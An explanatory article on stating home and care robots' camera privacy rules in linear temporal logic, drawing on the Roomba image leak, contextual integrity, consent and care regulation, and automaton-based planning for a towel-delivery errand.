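# Specifying and verifying privacy constraints for home and care robots

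## The problem and the tools needed to state it

A privacy constraint for a robot is a condition on where the robot goes, what it senses or what it shares, stated precisely enough for a machine to check. Such constraints matter because home and care robots carry cameras into bedrooms and bathrooms. Residents state their demands in ordinary words, such as "no camera in the bathroom", which don't settle whether the camera may run if nobody ever looks at the pictures, or whether the robot may film the bathroom from the corridor. Formal methods, the part of computer science that states requirements in logic and checks systems against them, has tools for making such demands precise, but much of the difficulty lies in deciding exactly what to state.

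### The Roomba images

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum photographed a young child and a woman on a toilet, and the pictures ended up on Facebook (PetaPixel, *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet*, 2022). MIT Technology Review broke the story on 19 December 2022 and followed it up with *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). According to a passage of the original report reprinted by the research blog beSpacific, the images went from homes in North America, Europe and Asia to iRobot's servers, then to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies labelled training data, and then to the contract workers who label it.

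Those workers were the source of the leak. In one 2020 project, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in pictures of home interiors, some of which showed residents' faces, and shared at least 15 in social media groups. Eileen Guo, who reported the story, said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that they meant no harm and wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes very different from their own. The picture of the woman on the toilet carried a note telling labellers not to tag it because it was there only for context. iRobot confirmed that the images were its own and ended its contract with Scale AI.

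iRobot's defence was consent. The company said that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed agreements, and that the robots wore a sticker announcing the recording. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, likewise describes the images as collected with user consent. Nearly a dozen participants disputed this to MIT Technology Review. The agreements that they shared with the magazine covered machine learning and never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the pictures.

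iRobot said the agreements encouraged participants to remove anything they considered sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot was running. This instruction applied to the household and put no condition on the robot. Albert Fox Cahn, director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, pointed out that it is unrealistic to control where a child is at every moment in their own home. A machine-checkable rule would move at least part of that burden onto the robot.

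### Robots with cameras in 2026

Vacuum cleaners with cameras remain the most familiar case, and humanoids are now joining them. 1X takes orders for NEO, a humanoid that folds laundry and tidies shelves. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a price of $20,000 for early access and a subscription at $499 a month. New Atlas reported that NEO has two 8-megapixel cameras and four microphones. 1X has started full production in California and plans to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. San Francisco residents can already hire a humanoid cleaner from the startup Tau Robotics for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households (CBS News, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, August 2026).

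Humanoids are further from being used for care. 1X wants NEO to eventually help elderly people and people with disabilities, but the company admits that it is still refining those uses, according to Abdullahi in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*. Telemedicine has used a simpler machine for longer, a video-call screen on a motorised base. Rueben and Smart (2016) observe in *Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction* that the base lets the remote caller control the view, whereas in an ordinary video call the person at home points the webcam.

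Removing the camera would solve the problem but would also remove most of the robot's usefulness. A vacuum cleaner needs vision to steer around shoes, socks and pet waste. A humanoid has to find things that people have moved. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) contrasts the factory line, where the light is steady and parts always lie the same way, with a flat where the cat sleeps on the keyboard and the cups went into a different cupboard last night. Simulators cover this variety poorly, so manufacturers also want pictures from real homes as training data. The Roomba images were sent abroad for this training, and the robot did not need anyone in Venezuela to see the bathroom in order to avoid the furniture.

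### Five stages of using a camera

The phrase "using the camera" covers five stages, and a ban may target any of them. During capture, the sensor turns light into an image. Processing on the robot extracts something from the image, such as the position of a sock. Storage keeps a copy. Transmission sends a copy off the robot. Viewing means that a person looks at the image.

Manufacturers tend to make promises about one of the later stages. iRobot told Marketplace that its retail Roombas immediately delete any image in which they detect a person. This limits storage but presupposes capture and processing, since the robot must take a picture before its software can find a person in it. Ecovacs, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums, limits transmission. A company spokesperson said, in a statement reproduced in Bruce Schneier's blog post *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their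 AI* (Schneier, 2024), that the robot anonymises user information on board and uploads only the anonymised data. Computerra reports that the first buyers of NEO must accept that a remote operator may see them and their home. None of these promises would satisfy a resident who wanted no capture in the bathroom.

The stages depend on one another, but they do not form a simple chain. A ban on capture makes the other four bans unnecessary, because without capture there is no image. A ban on storage prevents much less, because a live video feed can reach a stranger's screen without anyone saving a frame.

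Bans on the later stages also depend on more things going right. *Tu robot aspirador sabe algo más que aspirar* (Babiloni, 2026) describes how researchers in 2024 exploited a vulnerability in an Ecovacs Deebot X2 and watched through its camera. No promise by the maker about its own uploads would have prevented this, because the camera worked and the robot had a network connection. The unwelcome viewer may also live in the home. Babiloni describes a man in Taiwan who used the family's robot vacuum to record his wife's affair in 2023. He won his civil case but was sentenced to five months in prison for invading her privacy. A rule that kept every image inside the home would not have protected her.

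All this favours banning capture wherever the robot can manage without it. But the ban also stops the robot from using its camera in a room where it may have a job to do.

### A flat, a robot and a towel

Suppose a small flat has a kitchen, a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom, each with a single door that opens onto a shared hall. A robot with one camera stands at its charger in the living room. A resident wants a towel brought to the bathroom, and the clean towels are in the kitchen. The robot has to drive through the hall to the kitchen, pick up a towel, come back through the hall and enter the bathroom. It passes the bathroom door whether or not the door is open.

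To reason about this errand, an engineer first decides what to keep track of. Three variables will do for a start: the room the robot is in, the place of the towel (kitchen, gripper or bathroom) and whether the camera is capturing. A state gives each variable a value, so the model has 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 possible states. A trace is the sequence of states that the robot passes through in one run. Here is one for the towel:

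| Step | Robot | Towel | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | living room | kitchen | on |
| 1 | hall | kitchen | on |
| 2 | kitchen | kitchen | on |
| 3 | kitchen | gripper | on |
| 4 | hall | gripper | on |
| 5 | bathroom | gripper | off |
| 6 | bathroom | bathroom | off |

After step 6 the robot stays where it is, and the last state repeats forever. The repetition is a useful convention because the standard logic for such sequences assumes they never end.

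### Linear temporal logic

That logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. Its formulas start from statements that are true or false in a single state. For the flat, let *bath* stand for "the robot is in the bathroom", *cam* for "the camera is capturing" and *delivered* for "the towel is in the bathroom". Formulas combine these statements with the usual connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then"). LTL adds operators that refer to later steps of the trace.

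- G φ, "always φ", is true at a step if φ is true at that step and at every later one. The camera is always off while the robot is in the bathroom: G(*bath* → ¬*cam*).
- F φ, "eventually φ", is true at a step if φ is true then or at some later step. The towel eventually reaches the bathroom: F *delivered*.
- X φ, "next φ", is true at a step if φ is true at the step after it. Whenever the resident says "stop", the camera is off at the next step: G(*stop* → X ¬*cam*).
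- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true at a step if ψ is true then or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that. The robot stays out of the bathroom until someone answers its knock: ¬*bath* U *answered*.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The trace in the table satisfies the first two formulas because the camera is off at steps 5 and 6, when the robot is in the bathroom, and the towel arrives at step 6. If the camera were on only at step 5, the first formula would still fail for the whole run, regardless of what the robot did afterwards.

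The exact definitions have consequences that are easy to miss in the English sentences. F sets no deadline, so a robot complies however late it delivers the towel. U requires its second part to come true at some point, so if nobody ever answers the knock, the last formula is false even if the robot waits in the hall for ever. Most residents would see nothing wrong with a robot that did this, so the "weak" version of until, which doesn't require that an answer ever comes, suits them better.

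Writing the formula down also shows differences between requirements that sound alike. 1X lets NEO's owners mark rooms as no-go zones. New Atlas describes these as places where the robot will not go, which for the bathroom is G ¬*bath*. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as rooms the robot may not enter under remote control, or G(*remote* → ¬*bath*), where *remote* means that a human operator is driving. The first rule prevents the robot from bringing the towel into the bathroom at all, while the second lets it do so on its own, with the camera running.

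The five stages raise a similar problem. Suppose that the resident objects only to transmission and an engineer writes G(*bath* → ¬*send*), where *send* means that the robot is transmitting an image. The robot can capture and store images in the bathroom, then transmit them from the hall without violating the formula. The formula restricts where the robot can transmit, but the resident cares where the image was captured. The rule therefore needs to track the origin of each image. If *sendbath* means "the robot is transmitting an image that it captured in the bathroom", the rule becomes G ¬*sendbath*.

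Viewing is harder to express in a formula. Labellers saw the woman on the toilet on their screens, far from the robot, and no variable in the robot's state changes when someone views an image there. A rule against viewing needs a model that includes the servers, the contractors and the people who work for them, and any conclusion from that model depends on assumptions about how those people behave. Guo concluded of iRobot's arrangement that a system is not secure if it depends on gig workers whom the company cannot control.

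Engineers can use a finished formula for planning, model checking and runtime monitoring. A planner searches for a sequence of actions, here a route and camera settings, whose trace satisfies the formula. A model checker automatically searches every behaviour of a model for one that violates the formula. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the robot's states as it operates and reports or blocks violations.

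### What the robot should not do

The towel errand includes something to achieve, F *delivered*, and something to avoid, G(*bath* → ¬*cam*). Rueben and Smart argue that roboticists usually think of a robot's behaviour as a list of "do"s and neglect the "do not"s. They call work on the first "positive design" and work on the second "negative design". Some prohibitions get attention anyway because they are obvious from the task. A robot that keeps driving into walls will not reach the bathroom, and its engineers will notice. Privacy violations are easier to miss, since a robot that films the resident in the shower delivers the towel just as well as one that does not. Rueben and Smart attribute the neglect to the fact that few applications have so far needed these prohibitions clearly and urgently enough to justify the extra effort. They were writing in 2016, and that reason is much weaker now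 that a humanoid is on sale for private homes.

A prohibition alone is not enough, because a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies G(*bath* → ¬*cam*). The engineer has to specify F *delivered* ∧ G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) and then check whether any robot with this camera can satisfy both parts in this flat.

Rueben and Smart also advise anyone who uses the word "privacy" to specify which sense they mean, if possible as something measurable. Leaving aside who in the household decides what is private, a privacy demand can take one of four forms. A place rule, such as "camera off in the bathroom", depends on which room the robot is in. A view rule limits which parts of the home may be in the camera's view, wherever the robot stands, so it also applies when the robot is in the hall outside an open bathroom door. A content rule limits what may appear in an image, for example "no faces". An information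 rule limits what an observer can infer from the robot's data or behaviour, such as whether someone is in the bathroom now.

The Roomba picture violated the kind of demand that the first three forms can express. The fourth form is needed because a robot reveals a lot about a household even without taking photographs. According to Babiloni, a robot vacuum in ordinary use records the home's layout and size, its furniture and floor types, and the hours and habits of cleaning. Manufacturers can use this data to improve navigation, but also to profile customers and sell targeted advertising.

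## Who decides what is private, and what the rule protects

The formula G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) protects a room, but residents probably care more about something that usually happens there. An engineer who guesses wrong about what that is will write a rule that turns the camera off when it would be harmless and leaves it on when residents want privacy.

### What makes a bathroom private

A bathroom might be private because of the room itself, the activity (washing, using the toilet), the state of undress or the presence of a person. Rules based on these reasons give different results in three cases: a nurse washes the resident in bed, the bathroom is empty, and the resident stands undressed in the living room. The table shows whether each rule would turn the camera off in each case.

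| The rule turns the camera off for | Nursing care in the bedroom | Empty bathroom | Undressed in the living room |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bathroom | no | yes | no |
| washing, toileting and intimate care | yes | no | no |
| undress | yes, unless the care leaves the clothes on | no | yes |
| any person in front of the camera | yes | no | yes |

The room rule gets all three cases wrong if we assume that nobody minds pictures of an empty bathroom, though some people would mind if there were incontinence pads on the shelf. Adding more rooms to the rule helps, but it is hard to know where to stop. RQIA's *Guidance on the use of Overt Closed Circuit Televisions (CCTV)* (2016), from Northern Ireland's care regulator, advises against cameras wherever people normally receive personal care or could reasonably expect relative privacy. Its examples include bedrooms, sanitary accommodation, dining rooms,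 lounges and the corridors that residents use. In the example flat, that leaves only the kitchen. A robot that needs its camera to steer could not leave its charger under such a list, although a fixed security camera could comply with it.

England's regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), puts more weight on the activity. CQC's *Protect people's privacy when you use surveillance* advises care providers to avoid recording intimate care or people privately observing their religion, and tells staff who wear body cameras to switch them off during intimate care. A body camera moves around the home as a robot's camera does, and a rule based on activity applies in whichever room the camera is in. Undress alone is too narrow a test, because people are usually clothed when they pray.

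A robot has to detect when intimate care begins, which a nurse already knows. If it uses a camera to do this, it has already captured the images the rule forbids. It could instead rely on a care schedule, a spoken command or a less revealing sensor, but any of these can be wrong.

Turning the camera off whenever a person is in view is right in all three cases but wrong for most of the day, because the robot could not look at a fully dressed resident who wants it to pass a cup. The rule also ignores who would see the picture. The resident doesn't mind the nurse seeing them undressed but would mind a great deal if a stranger in another country did.

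### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy around this difference in 2004. Under her theory, contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting it comes from, so privacy does not require secrecy. *Rules for Robots* (Xi and Oehlberg, 2026) sets out the five parameters that determine the norm for a given flow: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the conditions attached to the flow.

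Suppose the robot brings the towel with its camera on, against the rule, and captures one image as the resident steps out of the shower.

| Parameter | Value for this image | A change that could alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the resident | a visiting grandchild |
| Sender | the robot | the resident, showing a rash to a doctor |
| Recipient | the steering software on board | a contractor who labels images |
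| Information type | a naked body and the position of the bath mat | the position of the bath mat alone |
| Transmission principle | used to put the towel down, then deleted | kept as training data |

All five need a value before anyone can judge the flow. The Roomba agreements gave machine learning as a purpose but did not list the people who would look at the pictures as recipients.

An engineer can treat the parameters as variables. The earlier rule G ¬*sendbath* stops the robot from transmitting any image captured in the bathroom. If *contractor* means that the recipient is a labelling firm, G ¬(*sendbath* ∧ *contractor*) stops the robot from sending these images to the firm but still lets the resident send one to a doctor. The weaker rule is harder to enforce because the robot has the recipient's network address but not the recipient's identity.

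The theory gives the form of a norm but not its content. Xi and Oehlberg quote the privacy researcher Nathan Malkin, who holds that norms must be "gleaned from the real world" and that a situation may have no single true norm. Few households have lived with a humanoid robot long enough to develop norms about it.

### Learned norms or fixed rules

One response is to let the robot learn privacy norms during use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, argue that privacy preferences are personal, context-dependent and mostly unspoken, so few users could write them down in advance. They worry most about what a robot can infer. A robot that notices a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen can conclude that the resident has diabetes, although no single observation is especially sensitive. A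 ban on particular rooms or images would not prevent this inference.

In their proposal the robot chooses its behaviour to maximise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ (R_task(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · C_privacy(sₜ, Iₜ, aₜ)).

At each step t, the robot is in state sₜ, draws an inference Iₜ about the user and takes an action aₜ. R_task rewards progress on the task, C_privacy is the privacy cost, λ is the weight this user puts on privacy, and γ discounts later steps. The robot learns λ and C_privacy from three kinds of feedback: instructions ("Never look at the documents on my desk"), corrections after a mistake ("That's private"), and hints such as turning the robot away or lowering one's voice. The position paper sets out a research agenda but does not test whether this works.

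Relying on residents to correct the robot is a poor policy for bathrooms, because the correction comes after the violation. For example, the robot would learn that a resident objects to being photographed only after taking the picture.

The formula also trades privacy against usefulness. Suppose delivering the towel is worth 10, filming the resident carries a penalty of 4, and λ is 2. If the robot can't deliver the towel without filming, doing both scores 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, which is better than the 0 it gets for doing neither, so it films. A large enough λ would prevent this, but nobody can tell beforehand what λ the robot will have learned. G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) forbids using the camera whenever *bath* is true, however useful filming would be, and an engineer can check a design against it before the robot enters the flat.

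Zhang and colleagues themselves list further problems. A norm that the robot learned in a home office may fail when a guest is present. A parent may want the robot to monitor a room where a teenager wants to be left alone. Someone could also deliberately train the robot to ignore ethical limits. But fixed rules have a weakness too, because they cover only what somebody thought of. The two approaches are closer than the paper's title suggests, since the instruction about the desk is itself a fixed rule that the robot would translate into a prohibited region of its cost function. It seems sensible to set fixed rules for the few demands that residents can state in advance and whose first violation does lasting harm, and to let the robot learn the many small ones.

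### What older adults asked for

The participants in Xi and Oehlberg's study came to a similar view. They were six people aged 71 to 82, two couples and two individuals, who took part in five sessions in their homes between August and December 2024. In the last two sessions, they designed a system of privacy rules for a social robot. They filled in worksheets and wrote short stories in which a robot nearly reveals something private.

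All six wrote that they wanted "total", "full" or "complete" control over the rules. They disagreed about whether a robot should learn rules by itself. Two were open to it, one of them because he couldn't think of everything himself. One woman refused. A couple, Karen and Bill, imagined the robot overhearing Karen confide in a friend and concluding that it could share the information with anyone. Even the two who were open to learning wanted the robot to ask before putting a new rule into effect. That would keep much of the benefit of learning, because the robot would still propose rules, and each would be as fixed as any other once a person approved it.

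The participants wrote blunt rules, such as "do not share what I do, where I go, or what I say". Xi and Oehlberg tentatively suggest a "default-deny" design, in which the robot reveals only what a specific rule permits and the user adds permissions as trust grows. Nearly all the participants named a recipient and a type of information in their rules, as contextual integrity would predict, but Xi and Oehlberg had taught them the theory just before they filled in the worksheets.

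Natural wording still caused problems. Karen pointed out that a robot with a rule about "inheritance" might not connect it with a remark about leaving John a sum of money. John doubted that anyone could verify the rules in advance and feared that a flaw might go unnoticed for years. Don wanted a log of everything the robot had revealed, to whom and when, to check against the rules.

Six healthy volunteers, none with a cognitive impairment, can't show what older people in general want. Their rules were also about what a robot tells other people, so applying them to cameras is a guess. The preference for a strict default probably still applies, but the blunt wording may not, because a robot needs its cameras to do its chores and doesn't need to tell anyone anything.

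### Switching off, and seeing through walls

Total control over a camera would at least include being able to turn it off. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018) describes three difficulties with this for an older person who lives with a robot that watches for falls. The person may not know which sensors are on. If they ask the robot to turn the sensors off, they have to trust that it did. And if they fall while the sensors are off, they may be unable to turn them back on.

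Schulz and colleagues suggest a compromise, a "snooze" that ends after a set time. This rule is easy to state, and anyone can work out the risk. If the resident falls five minutes into a half-hour snooze, the robot won't notice for 25 minutes. Schulz and colleagues leave each person to negotiate the balance between privacy and safety.

People manage privacy by moving out of sight, assuming that a robot they can't see can't see them. But an ultra-wideband sensor, a kind of radar, can pick up breathing or a heartbeat through a wall from several metres away. A robot in the hall with such a sensor could satisfy G(*bath* → ¬*cam*) and still detect that someone is in the bathroom. Schulz and colleagues suggest using the sensor only when the robot has trouble finding the person, and signalling when it is on. They also describe less intrusive substitutes, such as a laser scanner just above the floor,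 or thermal cameras, which one Japanese group used to detect falls in toilets.

The paper is conceptual and has no participants, but it reports earlier experiments. In one, people did not realise a robot could see behind itself. In another, older adults did more to protect their privacy in front of a plain camera than around a mobile robot. If these findings hold in real homes, residents can't be relied on to shield themselves from a robot, which is a reason to build the restriction into the robot.

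### Whose consent counts

The person who buys a robot can accept its terms of use, but the robot films whoever is in the room. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) borrows four kinds of consent from the common law of torts. Actual consent is a person's own willingness. Apparent consent exists when someone reasonably but wrongly believes that the person is willing. Presumed consent applies when nobody has asked but the person would reasonably be expected to agree, typically in an emergency. Constructive consent, the rarest, lets a minor, justified act go ahead over the person's objection. Consent can carry conditions and be withdrawn at any time, so a formal rule has to allow it to change during a run.

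A guest who passes a sticker announcing a camera and sits down without comment has given apparent consent at best. Sarathy and colleagues ask whether a robot vacuum may rely on apparent or presumed consent when it records in private areas of a house, but they do not answer the question. Where European data protection law relies on consent, it requires a clear affirmative act, so silence does not count.

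In care services, residents have the strongest say. CQC expects providers to involve people in any decision about recording in their private rooms, to document consent and review it regularly, and to make clear that nobody will suffer for refusing. Staff and visitors mostly have a right to know about the recording. In *Using surveillance in your care service*, updated in August 2025, CQC tells providers to inform everyone affected by open surveillance and says that providers may sometimes need consent. It also warns families who install their own cameras that staff or visitors may object and could take legal action.

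Relatives tend to favour cameras more than residents do. Local Government Lawyer's *Care watchdog board to consider final report on use of surveillance* reports that an official told the CQC's board about research in which 90% of families supported cameras, compared with fewer than half of residents. The figures predate the regulator's first guidance and concern cameras in general. Still, a gap that wide is a good reason not to treat a relative's wishes as the resident's own.

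The question is hardest when the mother has dementia. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 applies to people aged 16 and over. CQC's *Mental Capacity Act* explains that staff must first do what they can to maximise the person's capacity, then assess it and, if the person lacks capacity, make the decision in their best interests. For cameras, the CQC's checklist asks for a written record of that decision. Being a relative doesn't by itself give someone the power to consent. The law firm Ward Hadaway's *The use of surveillance in care homes* states that family members can consent only under a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, and that without one the provider needs the court's permission, which is stricter than the CQC's checklist.

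Xi and Oehlberg's participants also turned to powers of attorney. One participant, Historic, wanted a second person to witness important changes to the robot's rules, in case the two saw things differently. John suggested that the robot might test whether its user's thinking was still consistent. That would be a bad way to decide who controls the robot, since it would have to gather some of the most sensitive information about its user.

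A rule that a resident sets early can still influence decisions after they lose capacity. The Act directs whoever decides for them to consider their past wishes, especially ones they wrote down while they had capacity. A dated "No camera in the bathroom" rule saved in the robot's settings looks like good evidence of such a wish, although it would not bind the decision-maker.

### What the law requires of the camera

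The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 5 requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Article 25 applies this principle to design by requiring the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, to build in suitable safeguards both when choosing the means of processing and during the processing. By default, the controller may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers the amount collected, the extent of processing, the storage period and who has access.

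Article 2 of the GDPR exempts a private individual's purely personal or household activity. The exemption will usually cover a resident whose own robot keeps every image on board, and a guest who objects to being filmed must then rely on other law. It does not cover a manufacturer that receives the images, or a care company that brings a robot into a client's flat. Article 25, which requires data protection by design, applies only to controllers. A company that sells a robot and never handles its data is not normally a controller, however badly it designed the camera settings.

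The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but they had not passed the Council by June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported. The Council's latest compromise text at that time had dropped three of the four main reforms.

English care providers must also satisfy the CQC, which treats surveillance as part of a person's care if its purpose is to keep them safe or monitor their wellbeing. The CQC's *Set out your reasons for using surveillance*, updated in May 2026, requires a legitimate purpose and asks providers to consider whether something less intrusive would do. Providers must complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, whenever the surveillance poses a high risk to people's rights. The CQC's examples of high-risk surveillance include innovative new technologies, a category that would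 probably cover a care robot with a camera.

### Which duties a machine can check

Some of these duties can be written as conditions on a trace. Let *care* mean that intimate care is under way, and let *approved* mean that the person concerned has approved the transmission.

| Duty | Condition a machine can check | Judgement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Body cameras off during intimate care (CQC) | G(*care* → ¬*cam*) | when intimate care begins and ends |
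| Storage no longer than necessary (GDPR) | the robot deletes each image within a set number of steps | how long the purpose requires |
| No access for an indefinite number of people unless the individual intervenes (GDPR) | G(*send* → *approved*), which is stricter | whether the person understood what they approved |
| Only necessary data (GDPR) | the camera is on only during listed tasks | which tasks need a camera |
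| Best interests (Mental Capacity Act) | a dated decision is on file | whether the decision is a good one |

The storage rule must express its time limit as a number of steps because LTL has no clock. If a step lasts one minute, "within ten minutes" becomes "at one of the next ten steps". The law does not set the ten-minute limit, so somebody has to choose and justify it, and the impact assessment is a natural place to do so.

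For storage and the list of tasks, a person can make the judgement once, before the robot starts work, and the robot can apply it from then on. But intimate care requires a new judgement every time a nurse enters the bedroom. The formula is only as reliable as whatever sets *care* to true. If the robot misses the start of a wash, it will film the wash while its records show full compliance.

In the example flat, if the resident owns the robot and the images stay on it, the GDPR and CQC duties in the table do not apply. The robot then has only the rules its maker shipped and the resident chose. Karen said that a person who buys a new robot "may not even think about privacy rules", so the factory settings matter.

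## Rules about place, such as no camera in the bathroom

A manufacturer that wants to ship a robot with a bathroom rule already switched on has at least four to choose from.

- Never enter: G ¬*bath*.
- Camera off: G(*bath* → ¬*cam*).
- Camera off when occupied: G((*bath* ∧ *occupied*) → ¬*cam*), where *occupied* means that someone is in the bathroom.
- Nothing kept: G(¬*storebath* ∧ ¬*sendbath*). The robot never stores or transmits an image that it captured in the bathroom, wherever it is at the time.

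The table shows which runs each rule allows.

| Run | Never enter | Camera off | Off when occupied | Nothing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot leaves the towel in the hall | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It enters with the camera off | no | yes | yes | yes |
| It films the empty bathroom to steer and discards the images | no | no | yes | yes |
| It films the empty bathroom and sends an image to its maker | no | no | yes | no |
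| It films the resident in the shower to steer and discards the images | no | no | no | yes |

Any run that satisfies "never enter" also satisfies the other three rules. "Camera off" is stricter than "off when occupied" and "nothing kept", because a camera that never runs in the bathroom produces no images there. Neither of those two rules implies the other, as the last two rows show. All four rules allow the robot to film the bathroom from the hall through an open door. Only a view rule can prevent this.

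The weaker rules are also harder to check. Checking "camera off" requires knowing only which room the robot is in and whether its camera is on. Checking "off when occupied" requires a way to detect people without the camera, and a motion sensor may well report an empty room when the resident is lying still in the bath. Checking "nothing kept" requires software that tracks where every image came from.

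NEO's no-go zones, as The Robot Report describes them, are a "never enter" rule. Of the four rules, the camera-off rule is the strictest one that still lets the robot into the bathroom for the towel errand.

### Planning with one state missing

To see how a planner obeys the camera-off rule, leave out the towel for now and keep track only of the room and the camera. Five rooms and two camera settings make 10 states. At each step the robot drives through one door, switches its camera or waits. (The trace in the first section let it switch the camera and enter the bathroom in a single step, which is too generous.)

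The rule forbids exactly one state, the bathroom with the camera on. The planner deletes it, along with the two ways of reaching it: driving in from the hall with the camera on, and switching the camera on inside. In the nine states that remain, the robot can enter the bathroom only from the hall with the camera off. The shortest delivery looks like this, if we count reaching the kitchen as taking the towel and reaching the bathroom as leaving it there:

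| Step | Room | Camera | Towel errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | living room | on | not fetched |
| 1 | hall | on | not fetched |
| 2 | kitchen | on | fetched |
| 3 | hall | on | fetched |
| 4 | hall | off | fetched |
| 5 | bathroom | off | delivered |

The rule costs the robot one extra action, the switch at step 4.

At steps 1 and 3 the robot is in the same state, in the hall with the camera on. But it should go to the kitchen at step 1 and get ready for the bathroom at step 3. The last column distinguishes these steps, and the nine states don't include that information.

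An automaton supplies this memory. It reads the trace one state at a time and stores only enough information to determine whether the formula holds. For F(*kitchen* ∧ F *bath*), "the robot reaches the kitchen and after that the bathroom", it needs three states, listed in the last column. The planner then forms the product of the map and the automaton by pairing every map state with every automaton state, which here gives 9 × 3 = 27 pairs.

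The product is like three copies of the flat, stacked as the floors of a building. The robot starts on the bottom floor. It moves to the middle floor when it reaches the kitchen, and from there to the top floor when it reaches the bathroom. If it enters the bathroom before it has been to the kitchen, it stays on the bottom floor. Any path to the top floor is a plan for the delivery, so an ordinary shortest-path search will find one.

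The camera-off rule adds no floors because whether a state breaks it doesn't depend on what happened before. The rule "stay out of the bathroom until someone answers the knock" depends on whether anyone has answered yet, so it doubles the number of floors to six.

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes the general method. Software can translate any LTL formula into an automaton. Since LTL traces never end, the planner looks for a "lasso", a path leading into a loop that the robot can repeat forever and that passes through an accepting state of the automaton. In the flat, the loop is the robot waiting in the bathroom after the delivery. In the worst case the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the formula, but in practice it is usually much smaller.

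So far, only the robot has moved around the flat. If people can walk in, the planner has to treat them as opponents in a game and find a strategy that wins whatever they do. Suppose the rule is "off when occupied" and the resident may enter the bathroom at any step. The robot has to choose its camera setting before it knows whether anyone will be there, so it can guarantee this rule only by following the stricter one and keeping the camera off whenever it is in the bathroom.

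An engineer can avoid this problem in two ways, but neither seems good enough for a bathroom. The first is to add an assumption, such as "nobody comes in while the robot is inside", and require the rule only if the assumption holds. The robot then still satisfies the specification if someone does come in and it films them. The second is to allow a delay, G((*bath* ∧ *occupied*) → X ¬*cam*), which accepts one step of filming.

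### When the errand needs the camera

Suppose the robot can't hang up the towel without seeing the rail. The errand then has to end in the bathroom with the camera on, but the planner has deleted that state. It searches the whole product and finds no plan. Because the search is exhaustive, this shows that no route or order of actions can complete the errand without breaking the rule, at least in this model of the flat.

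Tumova and colleagues list several things that engineers do when no plan exists. Applied to the towel, they look like this:

- Revise the specification. The robot leaves the towel on a hook outside the bathroom door.
- Add an assumption. The rail is always in the same place, so the robot can hang the towel from memory.
- Extend the robot's skills. It finds the rail by touch or with a laser scanner.
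- Measure how badly each plan violates the specification and choose the least bad. The robot switches the camera on for the two seconds in which it hangs the towel.

The last remedy is wrong here if it lets the planner relax the privacy rule, because that brings back the trade-off between privacy and usefulness that a fixed rule was meant to exclude. It works well if the planner may relax only the requirements of the errand, since a failure such as hanging a towel on the wrong hook is minor.

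The conflict can arise with NEO, a robot that people can buy. Fortune (2025) reported that for a task as complicated as cleaning the bathroom, NEO's owners had to let a 1X employee with a VR headset access the robot's body and cameras. A household that required cameras to be off in the bathroom could not have used NEO to clean it.

### Photographing meeting rooms

A published example of a place rule for a camera comes from an office. In one scenario of Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, a team of robots photographs three of six meeting rooms, and for privacy the camera must be off everywhere else. The robots also have to carry a confidential document from one desk to another without crossing a public area, and guide a visitor to a meeting room. The map is a grid of 30 × 7 cells with 14 desk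 areas. In the notation used here, the formula for the first photograph is

F(*m1* ∧ *photo*) ∧ G(¬*meeting* → ¬*camera*),

where *m1* is the first meeting room and *meeting* is true in any of the six.

The office rule forbids the camera everywhere except in the listed rooms, whereas the bathroom rule, G(*bath* → ¬*cam*), forbids it only in the bathroom. The office rule is a default-deny rule of the kind that Xi and Oehlberg suggested for what a robot tells people.

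Luo and Liu split a mission into a tree of short formulas instead of one long, flat formula. For this scenario, the flat formula gives an automaton with 180 states and 1,749 transitions, while the automata for the tree have 30 states and 49 transitions in total. With six robots in random starting positions, their planner took an average of 14.5 seconds to find a plan over 20 runs. The older method for flat formulas, which they programmed themselves because no public code existed, found no plan within an hour.

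That method and the scenario both come from *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Temporal Logic Goals* (Schillinger, Bürger and Dimarogonas, 2018), which used the map of a real Bosch office floor for about a hundred employees. Its planner solved the flat version in 194.7 seconds with six robots and in 113.1 seconds with two, and real robots carried out the two-robot plan. So the one-hour timeout doesn't show that the flat formula is impractical to solve. The difference may come from the map or the new implementation.

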